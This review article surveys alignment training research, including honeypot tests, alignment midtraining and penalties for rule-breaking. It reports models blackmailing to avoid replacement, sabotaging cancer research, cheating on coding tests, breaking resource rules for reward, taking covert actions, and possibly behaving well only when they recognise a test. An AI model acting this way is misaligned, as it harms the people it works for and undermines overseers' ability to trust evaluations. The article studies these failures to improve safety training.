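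The researchers had Claude generate thousands of similar dilemmas, kept only the transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This produced the drop from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to oppose deception, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in these transcripts too, but it reasoned more about its obligations. Training on the best set cut misconduct to about 3%. The size of the sets doesn't explain the difference, since repeating some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per set gave similar results.

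The model may have learned so little from the plain examples because it already behaved that way most of the time. As a rough illustration, suppose a model behaves well in 78% of such dilemmas. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p, which is 0.36 bits for good behaviour and 2.18 bits for bad. Training changes a model more when an example is unexpected, so one bad example could have as much effect as several good ones. Real training also depends on every word of the response, so added reasoning could make a good example more informative.

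Kutasov and colleagues then tried data that looked much less like the test. In these conversations, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, while the assistant has no decision of its own to make and no tools to use. The table gives the average misconduct over the three honeypot tests. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Training data | Amount | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
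| Test-like dilemmas, plain good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| Test-like dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the advice matched the result of training on the test-like data with one twenty-eighth of the tokens. The model trained on the advice also had the least misconduct overall on a broader automated assessment. So a model can learn to behave well in a honeypot from conversations that don't resemble one. This counts against any version of the relevance-first position that judges relevance by surface resemblance to the test.

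But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the subject matter. After drafting each piece of advice, Claude rewrote it to follow the relevant part of its *constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants the model to have. Advice that skipped this step reduced misconduct by 3 points, to 19%, compared with a drop of about 21 points for the rewritten advice. Claude apparently didn't rewrite the test-like responses this way, so much of the advantage of the advice may come from better responses. Rewriting the test-like responses in the same way would show how much.

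### How training spoils a test

A honeypot test is useful because it stands in for thousands of situations that nobody can test. Once a developer trains a model on situations like those in the test, a good score is no longer much evidence of how the model will behave in the untested ones.

Suppose the developer thinks new training is equally likely to have improved the model's conduct in general or only in situations like the training examples. Suppose also that, on a test unlike those examples, a model with a general improvement would score well 90% of the time and a model with a narrow one 10% of the time. A good score then raises the probability of a general improvement from 50% to 90%. If the test closely resembles the training examples, either model would score well 90% of the time, so a good score leaves the probability at 50%.

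Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on the test-like dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training and scored zero on the honeypots. In the experiments on Sonnet 4, the same training also did not reduce misconduct on a separate set of automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer.

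The model may also learn to recognise tests. Artificial dilemmas often share the same elements, such as a threat of replacement and a secret the model could exploit. After training on thousands of them, a model could treat that combination as a sign of a test and behave well only when it appears. More varied dilemmas would make the pattern harder to learn, but a situation that is strange enough may look like a test for that reason alone.

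There is still a reasonable case for training on the decisions that matter most, because a developer who leaves them out has to hope that good conduct in small matters will extend to large ones. Kutasov and colleagues themselves think direct training makes sense for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak. For broader faults, a developer could train on some kinds of dilemma and hold out others, as in the experiments that tested guard models on unseen failures. The held-out kinds remain a usable test as long as nobody trains on them.

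### Tools that the task did not need

Kutasov and colleagues also tested variety more directly. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its training against harmful behaviour was ordinary chat without tools. The researchers took a set of these chat environments, in which users make harmful requests or attempt jailbreaks, and kept the requests unchanged while adding descriptions of software tools and making the system prompts longer and more varied. The tools were never useful for the task.

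Mixing these environments with the simple ones made honeypot scores improve faster during reinforcement learning. The researchers call the gain "small but significant" when reporting the experiment, but in their introduction they describe the reduction in misconduct as substantial. Better-written example answers can't explain the faster improvement, because the model writes its own answers in reinforcement learning.

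However, some of the improvement may have come from adding tools, which made the training a little more like the honeypot tests. The experiment changed the tools and the system prompts together, so it's hard to tell which helped. A faster improvement also doesn't show that the simple environments would have ended up worse after longer training. Irrelevant text had similarly uneven effects on the agents trained in WebShop and other environments, but changes like these take so little effort that a modest gain may justify them.

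### Health advice and cheating at code

Jagadeesh and colleagues asked whether good conduct could spread as widely as emergent misalignment does. They had a language model write conversations covering 15 desirable traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, across 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with its own criteria for judging the answer. In one, a user wants to update the software on 620 warehouse robots to make their lights look brighter for a visitor arriving in 50 minutes. Most of the robots are in the middle of a job. A good answer avoids the risky update or limits it to a few idle robots.

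The researchers then trained models with reinforcement learning. The baseline used only OpenAI's standard mixture. In the other runs, these conversations replaced 5% of the mixture, and the amount of computing stayed the same.

| Conversations in the 5% | What the reward favoured | Result against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All domains | The desirable traits | Better on 44 of 53 tests, by 9.1 points on average |
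| Health only | Good conduct | Better on 17 of 19 tests, by 11.3 points on average |
| All domains | General helpfulness | No significant gain on any of 10 tests |

The last row is a control that shows varied situations were not enough by themselves. It used the same conversations as the first row but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, and brought no significant benefit. Rewarding the desirable traits significantly improved results on 7 of the same 10 tests.

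Most of the tests in the health-only row had nothing to do with health. One used programming problems that a model can pass only by cheating, and the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The score for avoiding deception in the model's written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. The gain on a general test of misalignment was only 0.037 and could easily be chance. The reverse also worked to some extent, as a model whose added conversations excluded health and science still improved on health tests.

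The two averages don't show that training on health alone works better than training on a mixture of domains, because they cover different sets of tests. Two models with identical gains on every test would still have different averages if one set contained more of the tests that are easy to improve. Both models had 5% of their training replaced, so scoring them on the same tests would give a fair comparison of one domain with many. Even then, the health-only training data might be narrow in subject but varied in other ways, because health conversations can call for honesty, caution and fairness.

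Part of the improvement came from refusing more often. On the conduct tests, the model trained on all domains refused 23.9% of requests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chat, the figures were 2.7% and 1.5%. But in cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It also did at least as well as the baseline on tests of science, mathematics and programming.

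The model may have behaved better partly because it recognised the tests. Sixteen of the 53 tests used conversations from real users, which should be harder to recognise as tests. The model improved on 14 of them, but the average gain was only 3.6 points, so the average gain on the other 37 tests must have been about 11.5 points. Recognition could explain this gap, or the real conversations may have left less room for improvement.

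Some of the tests came from an anti-scheming study published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Those tests measure *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming, as a sign of scheming. The model trained on all domains scored better on them, including a test of deceptive tool use, although its added training had not targeted how it used tools. Refusals rose by 10 points on the anti-scheming test and 16 points on the tool test, which probably explains some of the gain. When neither model refused, the score for avoiding deceptive tool use still rose by 0.072.

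### Teaching the reasons through documents

Developers can also try to teach good conduct before fine-tuning begins. *Alignment midtraining* continues pre-training on documents about how an AI should behave, such as essays, news reports or stories. Developers hope these documents will influence what a model learns from later examples.

How a model generalises from narrow training can depend on the reasons it has been given for the trained behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents explaining a preference for certain cheeses. The first copy's documents gave the reason that the cheeses were affordable, and the second's that they were American. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations expressing those cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable options in art and transport,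 and the second favoured pro-American political views.

The method also worked on honeypot tests, where the model was an email agent facing replacement. Training on documents that explained why an AI should accept being replaced, then fine-tuning on simple conversations, reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, left misconduct at 48% and 14%. Neither the documents alone nor the fine-tuning alone did nearly as well as the two together. With far more fine-tuning data, however, the conversations with reasoning matched the combined method on the second model without the documents.

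The same study expanded a set of five rules in two ways, adding either many subrules to cover more cases or explanations of the values behind the rules. The two expanded versions were equally long, and both reduced misconduct. Models sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify doing harm. The first Qwen model did this in 20% of cases with the original five rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations.

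Kutasov and colleagues had similar success with Claude. Training it on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about its constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found much less generalization. The researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose to behave well, another on as many about AIs that chose to behave badly, and a third on no such documents. All three then learned to reason about mathematics, code and general questions, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. On most chat tests, the models trained on the two kinds of documents behaved similarly, and on one, the model trained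 on documents about bad behavior behaved better. The three models' average scores on tests of them as agents did not differ significantly.

These results conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, while Li and colleagues found that documents did little without suitable fine-tuning afterwards. OpenAI also used documents about fictional choices, all from a single source. Its experiment is good evidence that such documents don't produce lasting good conduct by themselves, but weaker evidence on whether they help when later training also demonstrates good conduct.

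Later training can also weaken the documents' effect. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a shipping business in which a model assigns crews to trading runs. Their documents described AI dispatchers that followed a charter of fair rules even when another crew would have been cheaper. They fine-tuned the model on 8,192 assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required. In tests where the two differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the lowest price cut this to 13%.

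The 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents, which is less strange than it looks because they were the only fine-tuning examples that showed which motive should take priority. Worryingly, a developer might not notice the effect. In conversation, the model trained with the conflicting examples described and endorsed the charter about as often as the model trained without them. Real training data probably contain some examples that reward the wrong motive, and asking a model about its principles would not reveal their effect.

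Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents could make up for missing demonstrations. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. The largest model learned those five perfectly with or without the documents. It followed the other two 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents therefore extended good conduct beyond the demonstrated rules, but not reliably. A developer who can demonstrate all seven rules should do so, and this argument for variety does not depend on any claim about dispositions.

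### When breaking the rules pays

In the training described so far, the model could usually behave well without losing reward. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built tasks that an agent could always finish within the rules, but where it could earn more reward by breaking them, for instance by using an outside service more than it was allowed to. Shen trained a model with 4 billion parameters for reward alone and varied the share of tasks on which breaking the rules earned more reward. When that share was only 25%, the trained agent gained extra reward by breaking the rules in 97.9% of attempts on one kind of task.

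Subtracting a fixed penalty for any violation countered this, and the effect carried over to other tasks. After training on two kinds of task about limited resources, the agent faced 32 new tasks in which the rules on evidence changed partway through. For example, a manager might revise a requirement after the agent had passed the check. The agent trained with the penalty finished 89.1% of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained for reward alone. On tasks that combined changing evidence with changing permissions, the advantage was only 10.9 points.

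These figures compare two trained agents, so some of the difference may come from the penalty preventing damage rather than adding good conduct. The study also used one small model. Still, the transfer is larger than Claude showed after training on plain good examples, perhaps because of the training method. A penalty acts on violations the agent commits, while many of the good transcripts probably showed Claude what it would have done anyway.

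### One disposition or several

The best evidence for the disposition hypothesis comes from experiments that keep the training examples the same and change the apparent reason for them. The experiment on cheese preferences is one. In another, described in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) first trained a model with 120 billion parameters on documents saying that AIs behave badly only in a special test mode with an invented name. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice about money, medicine and extreme sports, using a system prompt that said it was in this mode.

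On six other kinds of test, without the invented word, the model misbehaved in 17% of cases. A copy trained on the same harmful examples with nearly the same prompts, but without the documents, misbehaved in 41%. The misconduct evidently spread less when the model had learned to connect the bad examples with a special mode rather than its normal character. However, the method did not work reliably on models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts similar to those used in training brought some of the misconduct back. A simpler technique, *inoculation prompting*, limited the wider misconduct about as well. It tells the model during fine-tuning to give harmful advice and drops the instruction afterwards.

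If a single disposition controlled all of a model's conduct, a model that did well on one test should usually do well on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average rank correlation between pairs of tests was only 0.107. The strongest common factor explained 28.2% of the variation, more than the 15.3% to 20.8% expected by chance, so the tests have something in common, but most of the variation has other sources.

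Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, give another reason to doubt that there is only one disposition. They trained 11 small models in three settings where half of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement or flattery. Larger models learned less of the harmful behaviour when acting as a life coach (a correlation of −0.84 with size), but more of it when acting as a general adviser or discussing politics (0.81 and 0.72). Most of the safety benchmarks they checked did not predict which models would become harmful.

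Several fairly broad dispositions would fit these results better. Training on truthful health advice could then improve honesty about code, because both depend on a tendency not to deceive. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that their tests may share such features with their training data. A supporter of relevance could call this relevance at a deeper level, but it still gives developers some reason to vary training, because training in honesty may do little for caution and nobody has a complete list of the dispositions that matter.

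Even a general disposition can depend on a narrow cue. In one of their honeypots, Kutasov and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more when they gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude.
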